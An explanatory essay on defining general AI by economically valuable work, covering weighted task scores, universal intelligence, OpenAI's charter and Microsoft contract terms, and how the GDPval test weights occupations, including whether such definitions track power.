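# Defining general AI by economically valuable work, and whether that definition tracks power

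## What does it mean to define general intelligence by a weighted set of tasks?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of tasks, rather than just one, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and expressly leaves economic value aside. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts such definitions by whether they cover anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. OpenAI's definition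 belongs to the last group, with economic value as its measure of importance.

An AI system that beat people at most paid work would transform the economy. It might or might not also be good at the things that let one state, party or company prevail over another. That depends partly on facts about AI systems and partly on how a definition based on weighted tasks adds up a system's performance.

### One score from many tasks

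Suppose a test contains many tasks and a system gets a score between 0 and 1 on each. To say how able the system is in general, the tester has to boil these scores down to one number, and the standard way is a weighted average:

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the system's score on task i, wᵢ is that task's weight, and Σ denotes the sum over all tasks. The weights are never negative and sum to one. A set of tasks with such weights is called a task distribution, because each weight can be read as the probability of drawing that task at random. S is then the expected score on a task drawn this way. A few proposals use averages that penalise low scores on individual tasks more heavily, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does, but these also need a list of tasks and a decision about how much each one counts.

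Giving every task equal weight still involves a choice of weights, because someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. If they split office work into fifty tasks and count soldiering as one, office work gets fifty times the weight. Averaging over every conceivable task does not avoid the choice either. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, cites the no-free-lunch results of learning theory, which show that all learning algorithms have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over every possible target function, so one system can beat another only on a distribution that favours some tasks.

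Majumdar concludes that the statement "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until somebody names the task distribution. The proof uses one task the system does well and one it does badly, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The system passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if all the weight is on the second. A related result is that, over a finite list of tasks with any weights allowed, the lowest possible value of S, and so the most a system can guarantee, is its score on its worst task.

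### Universal intelligence, and what replaces its weights

The best-known attempt to derive the weights from first principles is universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed as a definition that would fit any machine. They treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. Chess fits the same mould. The formula is

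Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds one. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts for about a thousandth as much.

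Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so no uniform weighting exists. They also wanted the measure to reward agents for preferring simpler explanations of what they have seen, which is generally the best strategy for an agent that does not know which environment it is in. They use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as an example. It does extremely well in one rather complex environment, which has a small weight, and badly almost everywhere else. Its universal intelligence is therefore very low, lower than that of a crude learner that keeps a table of what worked before. No program can compute K exactly, so the formula is a definition, and a practical test would have to approximate it.

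The formula has the same form as S, with expected reward in place of the task score and 2^(−K(μ)) in place of the weight. A definition by economically valuable work keeps the sum but replaces the simplicity weights with market weights, which are based on what buyers pay for a task, usually through wages or freelance prices. Theorists had already proposed definitions that allow other weights. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines a "pragmatic" general intelligence relative to any chosen distribution over environments and goals, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives each task an explicit weight for the subjective value of being skilled at it.

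Tasks could also be given power weights, hypothetical weights that reflect how much success at a task adds to an actor's ability to prevail over opponents. These are much harder to determine than market weights, because there is no equivalent of payroll data for them and they presumably change with the opponent.

Neither simplicity weights nor market weights are neutral. The simplicity of an environment depends on the reference computer, and Legg and Hutter conceded that changing the computer can change which of two agents ranks higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple computers. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score under a given set of simplicity weights. For any such AIXI, they constructed other admissible weights under which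 it scores almost zero while some other agent scores almost one. They also proved that any computable strategy, including doing nothing, comes close to the top score under some choice of weights, and they called the measure "entirely subjective". They acknowledged that the computers in these proofs are contrived, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to single out the natural ones.

Simplicity weights also favour very simple environments, which seldom contain a capable opponent. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) report that a prototype test built on these ideas gave humans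 about the same scores as fairly simple learning algorithms. One explanation they offer is that other agents rarely appeared in the test, so it hardly measured the ability to compete and cooperate. As a remedy, they explore filling the environments with agents that did well in earlier rounds. The lack of capable opponents is a serious gap for anyone interested in power, because power depends largely on how an actor fares against others who are trying to stop it.

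Market weights are more obviously slanted, because they favour whatever people with money want to buy. A task that nobody may legally sell gets a weight near zero, however much depends on it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that universal intelligence presents a choice of values as a technical matter, while economic definitions reduce scientific and social questions to a single economic metric.

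### Two invented systems

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of weights matters. It compares two AI systems on four families of tasks, using two sets of weights.

| Task family | Market weight | Power weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Engineering | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Network intrusion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
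| Organising people against opposition | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| **S under market weights** | | | 0.856 | 0.534 |
| **S under power weights** | | | 0.390 | 0.695 |

Under market weights, A scores far higher than B. Office work alone gives A a lead of 0.28, which is the weight of 0.70 times the score gap of 0.4. B's huge advantage at breaking into networks reduces that lead by less than 0.01. Under power weights, B leads by about as much as it trailed under market weights, although neither system has changed.

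Performance on any group of tasks with total weight ε can change S by at most ε, because each task's score lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the strategic tasks, meaning tasks whose success shifts military, political or coercive power between actors, are network intrusion and organising people. Under market weights, their ε is 0.02. A system that was perfect at office work and engineering but failed completely at both strategic families would score 0.98, while one that mastered only the strategic families would score 0.02. With any pass mark between these two figures, including any reasonable reading of "most work", the first system passes and the second fails.

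Leike and Hutter's result about AIXI rests on the same bound. They give a weight of 1 − ε to a single environment that punishes AIXI for its first move, which leaves a total weight of ε for everything AIXI is good at. The weights in a real scoring scheme can have a similar but milder effect. Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains weighted at 10% each. By their assessment, the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero on storing new long-term memories. A system that could never retain anything new could in principle score 90%.

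Reversing the ranking of A and B takes a large change in the weights. Suppose office work and engineering keep their market proportions, and the two strategic families share the rest of the weight equally. B overtakes A only once the strategic families carry about a third of the total. Majumdar describes the shift in weight that can turn a pass into a fail as arbitrarily small, but the proof of his theorem requires a shift larger than the share of failures the test allows, and a test that asks for success at "most" tasks allows many. A small shift can therefore fail only a system that was already close to the threshold. This makes slight errors in the market weights a weak objection to using them. The objection has to be that power depends heavily on tasks that get almost no market weight, which is an empirical claim that the arithmetic cannot establish.

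The example also relies on A and B each scoring much higher on some tasks than on others. A system with the same score on every task gets that score under any weights. If the abilities that earn money and those that win conflicts always improved together, the choice between market and power weights would matter little in practice.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) observe in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that putting weights on environments assumes that performance across them can be compared and summed. Pluralists about intelligence deny this. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, which works well on featureless ground but would work badly in a forest. On the pluralist view, no common scale ranks the ant against an animal that steers by landmarks. This is a strong objection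 to a weighted sum meant to measure intelligence as such, but it has less force against a sum with a stated purpose. Money is a common unit for paid work, whether or not it is a good measure of intelligence. Power has no unit as convenient, which is one reason to treat the power weights in the table as only an illustration.

### Sampling, averaging and the pass mark

So far the weights have been listed in a separate column, where anyone can inspect them. In real tests, weights can enter at several points, some of them easy to miss.

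Choosing the tasks for a test is already a form of weighting, because any task left out has a weight of zero. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own, where length is the time a human professional needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, all broadly relevant to software engineering. No formula applied to these data can directly measure ability in nursing or diplomacy. GDPval, OpenAI's test on work samples from 44 occupations, is far broader, but its scores also depend a good deal on which work was sampled.

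Averaging brings in a second layer of weights. METR's tasks fall into 79 families of related tasks, some much larger than others. If every task counts equally, the large families dominate the average, but if every family counts equally, a family with one task matters as much as a family with twenty. METR's compromise, based on the square root of family size, reduces the influence of the large families without removing it. *AlphaEval* (2026), a test of AI agents on business tasks, gives its six domains equal weight, so each of its 11 human resources tasks counts for about twice as much as each of its 23 procurement and operations tasks. Many of its task scores are themselves weighted averages of several checks, with weights that the developers agreed with experts in the field.

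A definition that requires a system to do "most" tasks needs two pass marks. One sets how well the system must do on a task for that task to count, and the other sets what share of the total must count. In Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises them, a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and an "Expert" one at the 90th. The next table applies three possible pass marks for individual tasks to the invented systems and gives the share of total weight on which each system reaches each mark.

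| Score needed on a task | A, market weights | B, market weights | A, power weights | B, power weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

System B can do all paid work if the bar is 0.5, but almost none if it is 0.7. At 0.7, it falls behind A even under power weights, where its average score was much higher than A's. OpenAI's wording leaves both the bar and the meaning of "most" open. The humans to outperform could be average workers or the best in the field, and "most" could refer to tasks, hours worked or pay.

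## Where did the "economically valuable work" definition come from, and how has it been used?

In 2005, thirteen years before OpenAI published its charter, the American computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed what he called the employment test, which measures progress in AI by the jobs that machines can do. According to the excerpt reproduced by the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Until then, the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs they can do acceptably.

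Nilsson wanted his employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine passes if the judges who converse with it take it for a human. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, mentions two of the complaints critics had already made about the Turing test, that it relied too heavily on language and that it was not grounded in the physical world. Nilsson's own argument started from the phrase "human-level". People do all these jobs, so a human-level machine ought to be able to do them too. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate them all, and he replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant. A machine's score on the employment test can also rise gradually, while a conversation test is usually pass or fail.

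The jobs came from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 of them, according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). His sample of 22 includes paralegals, geographers and computer programmers, as well as dishwashers, roofer's helpers and home health aides. Only the security guard's work has much to do with force, and the sample has no soldiers or politicians.

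According to MIRI's *What is AGI?*, Nilsson refined the test to count jobs that machines could automate, whether or not anyone has actually automated them, partly because many current jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. He also argued for general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a collection of special-purpose programs. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) quote this argument in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They adopted his proposal as a practical goal for their field because they thought human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in detail.

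MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, said the employment test seemed the hardest of four tests. The others were the Turing test, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree. MIRI suggested agreeing on a list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. It acknowledged that probably no one person could pass every exam.

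### The charter's wording

The phrase "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018. The measure is close to Nilsson's, though the charter cites no source for it. The charter sets a threshold instead of using Nilsson's sliding scale, requires systems to outperform humans rather than do acceptable work, and adds the requirement of autonomy.

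The threshold mattered because OpenAI had made promises that depended on it. The company said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Holding OpenAI to this would require knowing what counted as success, and almost every word of the definition is open to dispute.

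"Highly autonomous" has no agreed measure. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman proposes a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would research products, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, but Suleyman would allow a human to approve various steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. The charter gives no way to tell whether such a system is autonomous enough to count as "highly autonomous".

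"Outperform" could mean doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. Ben Goertzel, who helped build the AGI field, has used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that he could do everything it did for him, but it was faster. An employer who pays by the hour might say the model outperformed him, but someone comparing only the finished work would not.

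The charter uses the plural "systems", so a large set of narrow programs, each excellent at one job, might qualify, which Nilsson wanted to prevent. "Work" may or may not include physical work. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, done as well as a human or better. The word "cognitive" is not in the charter, and adding it removes jobs like dishwasher and roofer's helper from the test. A later Fortune article, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), changed "most" to "all", so the charter and its two paraphrases describe three quite different machines.

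Whether an AI system outperforms people at "most" work depends on what we count. The following invented economy has 100 full-time workers in four groups, and an AI system outperforms people at everything the first two groups do and nothing the other two do.

| Group | Distinct tasks | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | AI outperforms people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office support | 30 | 40 | $40,000 | $1.60 million | Yes |
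| Bookkeeping | 30 | 15 | $50,000 | $0.75 million | Yes |
| Care work | 20 | 25 | $40,000 | $1.00 million | No |
| Medicine and management | 20 | 20 | $180,000 | $3.60 million | No |

The system covers 60 of the 100 tasks and, if everyone works the same hours, 55% of the hours, so it is AGI by either count. It is not AGI by occupation, because it covers two of the four groups and half is not "most". It also fails by pay, because it covers $2.35 million of the $6.95 million, or 34%. A different system that mastered only medicine and management would cover 20% of the tasks and 52% of the pay, so it would be AGI by pay but not by tasks. The charter gives no reason to prefer one count over another.

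What counts as "economically valuable" also depends on whose prices are used, and from which year. Suppose the first system goes on sale and the price of office support and bookkeeping falls by 90%, while the amount of work and all other pay stay the same. The work it can do would then be worth $235,000 out of about $4.8 million, or 5%. Measured at current prices, the system would be further from being AGI because it succeeded. Using prices from a fixed earlier date avoids this, but someone has to choose the date. They also have to choose a country, since relative pay for the same occupations differs between countries.

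### AGI as a contract term

This sort of vagueness causes more trouble in a contract than in a mission statement. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' later announcements. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when that was. Fortune reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

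In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a much more concrete test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this was in addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The evidence is indirect because The Information relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, and neither company published the contract. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that were disclosed in court. Microsoft's $92 billion target makes a total of about $100 billion for all the early investors plausible, but it does not confirm that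 the contract tied AGI to that sum.

A profit test and a work test can easily give different results. A system that ran an advertising business could earn $100 billion while doing very little of the work that people do for pay. But if many firms sold systems that could do most paid work, competition might push prices down towards costs and leave none of them with much profit. The reported wording also refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Like Nilsson's refinement, that requires a judgement about what a system could do, which can't be made from the company's accounts alone.

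The two companies changed the procedure in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI that it made. A good deal depended on the verdict:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.

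The new terms gave Microsoft access to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so its access no longer depended on AGI. The announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it and who gains from the answer. He writes that a definition is less independent if its author profits from it, though that doesn't make it false. Before October 2025, OpenAI wrote the public definition, decided whether its own systems met it and stood to gain from deciding that they did. The panel ended OpenAI's sole control over that decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, as The Decoder pointed out after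 the deal.

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged. Under new terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, read it the same way. The announcement does not mention AGI, and neither had seen the contract, but it is hard to find anything in the published terms that a declaration of AGI could still affect.

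The term AGI came up in court soon afterwards, when Elon Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission went to trial. That mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but The Information reported that the trial mostly avoided the question of what AGI is. The judge told the jury that it was not a technical case and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

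OpenAI had also played down the term in its own statements. Desmarais (2026) reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the principles it issued in April 2026 give AGI much less prominence than the charter does and leave out the promise to step aside for a safer project. But the company did not withdraw the old definition, which was still on the charter page in August 2026.

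### The "AGI era" statement

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told the press briefing he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether this model met the definition. Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model," and he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

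Forlini quotes him as saying, more cautiously, that "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He added that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. He said he had once expected AGI to come as a single big moment, but it had arrived in bits and pieces.

Some coverage turned this into a statement by the company. The Axios headline attributes the "AGI era" line to OpenAI, although the article attributes it to Brockman. Two weeks later, Musser wrote in *Scientific American* that OpenAI had said AGI may have arrived or become imminent. The slip is understandable, since Brockman is the company's president and was speaking at a product launch. But he presented the claim as his own belief, and neither Axios nor Forlini quotes a formal declaration by OpenAI. He doesn't say in either account what share of paid work the model can do, which the charter's definition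 would require. He focused instead on the model's ability to operate a computer as a person would.

A year earlier, a formal declaration could have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, and under the October 2025 terms the panel would have had to examine the claim. By September 2026, OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technology, and Brockman could offer an opinion without any obvious contractual consequence.

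### Other economic yardsticks

Some researchers define advanced AI by its effect on the whole economy rather than by a list of tasks. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later versions put a number on the change, such as world economic growth about ten times faster than before. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing 30% a year doubles in less than three.

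One advantage of a growth figure is that statisticians already measure it. But it reflects a technology's effects only after people adopt it, so a system that could do most paid work would not count if laws banned it or customers were slow to use it. A growth figure also misses changes that do not raise output. An AI that let one country disarm another might leave world growth unchanged or lower it, though Karnofsky's broader wording could still cover that case.

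Surveys of AI researchers use two further definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" means that they can do the same for every occupation. In a 2023 survey, whose results Aguilera Briones cites, the median forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The survey predates three years of rapid progress, so these dates are a poor guide to what researchers expect now, but the 69-year gap between them is still informative. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to do every occupation as well. Perhaps the respondents thought that a job involves more than its tasks, such as answering for mistakes, or perhaps they just reacted to the wording. Either way, the gap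 is a problem for a definition based on "work" that doesn't specify whether work means tasks or jobs.

Another approach is to specify the numbers the charter leaves out, for instance by requiring AI to be able to do about 90% of the roles that people held in 2025. Fixing the year stops the target from moving as prices and jobs change, and 90% is clearer than "most". But this doesn't specify which roles AI can leave out, and the remaining 10% could easily include all of a country's generals, diplomats, spies and party leaders.

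### The case for the definition, and the main objection

There is a good case for economic definitions. The blogger amistrongeryet, in *Beyond the Turing Test*, thinks the key question about AI has changed from whether it can think to whether it can hold down a job. A tester can find out whether a machine can draft a contract that a client will accept by giving the same assignment to the machine and to a lawyer, while philosophers may never agree on whether the machine really understands the contract. What work AI can do also matters to people with no interest in theories of intelligence, because it affects their wages, their choice of career and their government's tax revenue. A worker deciding whether to retrain, for example, is helped more by knowing which jobs a system can do than by knowing its score on a reasoning test.

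Checking the whole definition is much harder than checking one assignment. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to compare several families of definitions and see which would support the claim that AGI had already arrived. He found that the economic ones could not settle the question without evidence of AI actually taking over labour. Nilsson's refinement was meant to make such evidence unnecessary, but it requires testing a very large number of jobs. Unlike some of its rivals, the definition can be checked in principle, but OpenAI has never published a procedure for deciding whether it has been met.

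The main objection is that economic value depends on what buyers want, how many other people can do the work and what the law allows, so it is not a cognitive property. A measure of intelligence should not change when the system stays the same, but in the invented economy above, the AI went from 34% of total pay to 5% without any change in the system itself.

A machine can also succeed at a job without the general competence people expect the job to require. MIRI's essay recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Chess programs later beat everyone without being good at much else. The essay says its writer might have made the same mistake about self-driving cars in the 1960s. Google's early ones relied partly on precise road maps made in advance, not the general competence he would have expected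 driving to require. An AI system could likewise pass many vocational exams using methods that would fail in an unfamiliar job. Nilsson's preference for systems that can learn any job would guard against this, but the charter has no equivalent.

Someone interested only in employment can accept all of this and keep the definition. If machines take over most paid work, it makes little difference to the people who did that work whether the machines are intelligent. The definition is harder to defend for consequences outside the labour market, and OpenAI is concerned about some of those. It promises in its charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and in April 2026 Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. Under the charter's definition, a system that did only a small part of the work people do for pay would not be AGI, even if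 it gave its owner a decisive advantage over rivals.

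## How are market weights built, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI never published a procedure for applying its charter's definition, but when it built the GDPval test it had to decide which work was economically valuable enough to include. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how they narrowed the whole US economy to 1,320 tasks. Most of the steps rely on official statistics, so gaps in those statistics carry over into the test.

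### From GDP to 44 occupations

The first step was to pick the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. Together they make up about three-quarters of GDP. This threshold excluded smaller sectors, including farming and construction.

Next, the researchers assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and ranked the occupations in each sector by wage bill, which is the number of workers times their average pay. They kept the top five "predominantly digital" occupations in each sector. Retail has only four, so the total is 44 instead of 45. The paper doesn't explain this, but the last retail occupation on the list is private detectives, with a wage bill of only $2.4 billion, so perhaps no other retail occupation counted as predominantly digital.

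Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 155.5 million American jobs with an average annual wage of $69,770, or roughly $10.85 trillion in all, so these workers earn a little over a quarter of the national total.

Each sector gets five places regardless of how much it pays, so the 44 occupations are not the ones with the highest total pay, even among digital occupations. Concierges, who earn $1.8 billion in total, were included under real estate. Human resources specialists, who earn about $75 billion, were left out, presumably because larger occupations filled the places in their sector. Patwardhan and colleagues say their budget did not cover every occupation and that they plan to add more.

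### The digital test

To decide whether an occupation was digital, the researchers used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each task as either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". An occupation counted as digital if the weighted share of its tasks labeled digital was at least 60%.

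The weights come from O\*NET's surveys, which rate each task on three scales:

- Frequency runs from 1 (yearly or less) to 7 (hourly or more).
- Importance has a maximum of 5.
- Relevance has a maximum of 100.

The researchers divided each of a task's three ratings by its maximum and took the simple average of the results. A task rated 5 for frequency, 4 for importance and 80 for relevance would score (5/7 + 4/5 + 80/100) / 3, or about 0.77. They then divided each task's score by the total for all the occupation's tasks to get its share, a step that doesn't take pay into account.

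The resulting weights vary little between tasks. An hourly task happens thousands of times as often as a yearly one, but moving from the bottom of the frequency scale to the top adds only 0.29 to a task's score. In the paper's worked example, counter and rental clerks have 16 tasks, so equal weights would give each task 6.25%. The heaviest task, working out charges and taking payment, gets 6.97%, and the lightest, handing out equipment at sporting events, gets 4.81%.

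The clerks passed with 63.86%. GPT-4o labelled ten of their tasks digital, including "Answer telephones", each with a weight of at least 5.67%. If it had labelled any one of them physical, the clerks would have failed. Under the prompt's wording, a good deal of work done away from a screen also counts as digital. Registered nurses are rated 81% digital because much of their work is knowledge work, even if they do it at a bedside.

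### A plain average, not a dollar-weighted one

Patwardhan and colleagues also priced every task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. The professional who wrote the task estimated the hours, and reviewers checked the estimate. The average price is about $391, and prices range from $8.53 to $32,028.70.

These prices do not affect the headline score. The main results come from an open set of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Professionals from the relevant occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Each model gets nine comparisons per task. The paper describes no weighting by dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, takes two summary figures from the public leaderboard, a win rate and a rate of wins plus ties.

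Each occupation therefore counts for 1/44 of the score, or 2.3%, regardless of its total wages. The next table compares each sector's total wages, based on the paper's figures, with its share of tasks.

| Sector | Share of US GDP | Pay of the chosen occupations | Share of that pay | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate | 13.8% | $62 billion | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Government | 11.3% | $118 billion | 4.0% | 11.4% |
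| Manufacturing | 10.0% | $199 billion | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Professional and technical services | 8.1% | $741 billion | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Health care | 7.6% | $586 billion | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| Finance | 7.4% | $407 billion | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Retail | 6.3% | $583 billion | 19.5% | 9.1% |
| Wholesale | 5.8% | $259 billion | 8.7% | 11.4% |
| Information | 5.4% | $36 billion | 1.2% | 11.4% |

A model that failed every task for general managers, registered nurses and software developers would lose less than seven percentage points from its score, although these three occupations account for 35% of the 44 occupations' total earnings. A score of 50% therefore does not mean that a model can match professionals on half of the economic value in even these 44 occupations.

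Weighting each task by its own price would not obviously be better. The most expensive task would carry about 6% of the full set's weight, as much as thousands of the cheapest tasks combined. Weighting each occupation's average by its wage bill would be closer to what "most economically valuable work" suggests, and anyone with the results by occupation could calculate it.

Equal weighting favours small occupations related to force or investigation. Police supervisors earn 0.6% of the total pay and private detectives less than 0.1%, but each occupation makes up 2.3% of the score. For an occupation that matters to power but has a small payroll, being on the list matters far more than how the scores are averaged.

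### What the tasks themselves leave out

Even within the 44 occupations, the test covers only some of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues list several exclusions:

- manual labour and other physical tasks
- work that depends on a lot of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have trouble writing down
- communication between people
- work that requires proprietary software
- work that requires access to personal information

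They also told contributors not to submit confidential or proprietary material and left out "dangerous or clearly harmful task types". Each task is a single, fully specified request for something such as a report or a spreadsheet, so the AI never has to work out what the job is or deal with someone who changes their mind.

There are good practical reasons for these exclusions. A grader can compare two spreadsheets much more easily than two negotiations, and no company would want its secrets in a public dataset. But the exclusions remove some kinds of work far more than others. They leave out a lawyer persuading the other side to settle and a police supervisor deciding to send officers into a building, but keep the lawyer's memos and the supervisor's reports and schedules.

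The open set covers 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14%) and 26 of the 41 general work activities (63%). The 1,470 are presumably just the tasks of GDPval's own 44 occupations, since *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) counts 18,796 O\*NET tasks in 923 occupations. The 208 tasks are about 1% of the whole database. The figure for work activities is higher partly because these are very broad categories, such as getting information, which turn up in almost any job.

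### Gaps in the official statistics

The wage figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which covers about 830 occupations. According to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the survey covers 22 of the 23 major occupational groups in the official classification, leaving out the military. The bureau's careers handbook has an entry for military careers, but lists their pay as "The annual wage is not available".

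The survey also leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, people who work for private households, unpaid family workers and most of farming. The $137 billion that GDPval gives for lawyers therefore leaves out the earnings of many partners who own their firms. The survey doesn't count a nanny employed by a family, or a parent who looks after the same children for free. A volunteer who knocks on doors for a political party has no wage to record.

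The survey covers state and local governments, but at the federal level it covers only the executive branch and the Postal Service. It excludes Congress and the federal courts.

The note does not mention illegal work. But the bureau draws its sample mainly from unemployment insurance files, so a member of a ransomware gang would be unlikely to appear in it, at least under that job.

O\*NET has a similar gap. It "does not collect data on military occupations", according to its page for *Military Enlisted Tactical Operations and Air/Weapons Specialists and Crew Members, All Other*. It does list 19 of them with short descriptions, in which artillery and missile officers' duties include launching intercontinental ballistic missiles and infantry officers develop battle plans. But it has no task ratings for them, so no one could apply GDPval's 60% test to them even with wage data.

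Some gaps are unrelated to force or politics. Patwardhan and colleagues found that O\*NET had no task ratings for legislators, but it also had none for software developers or paramedics. They filled in the missing weights by counting how often each task appeared in the occupation's task lists. The test still included software developers, who have a wage bill of $239 billion.

### Where the penetration testers went

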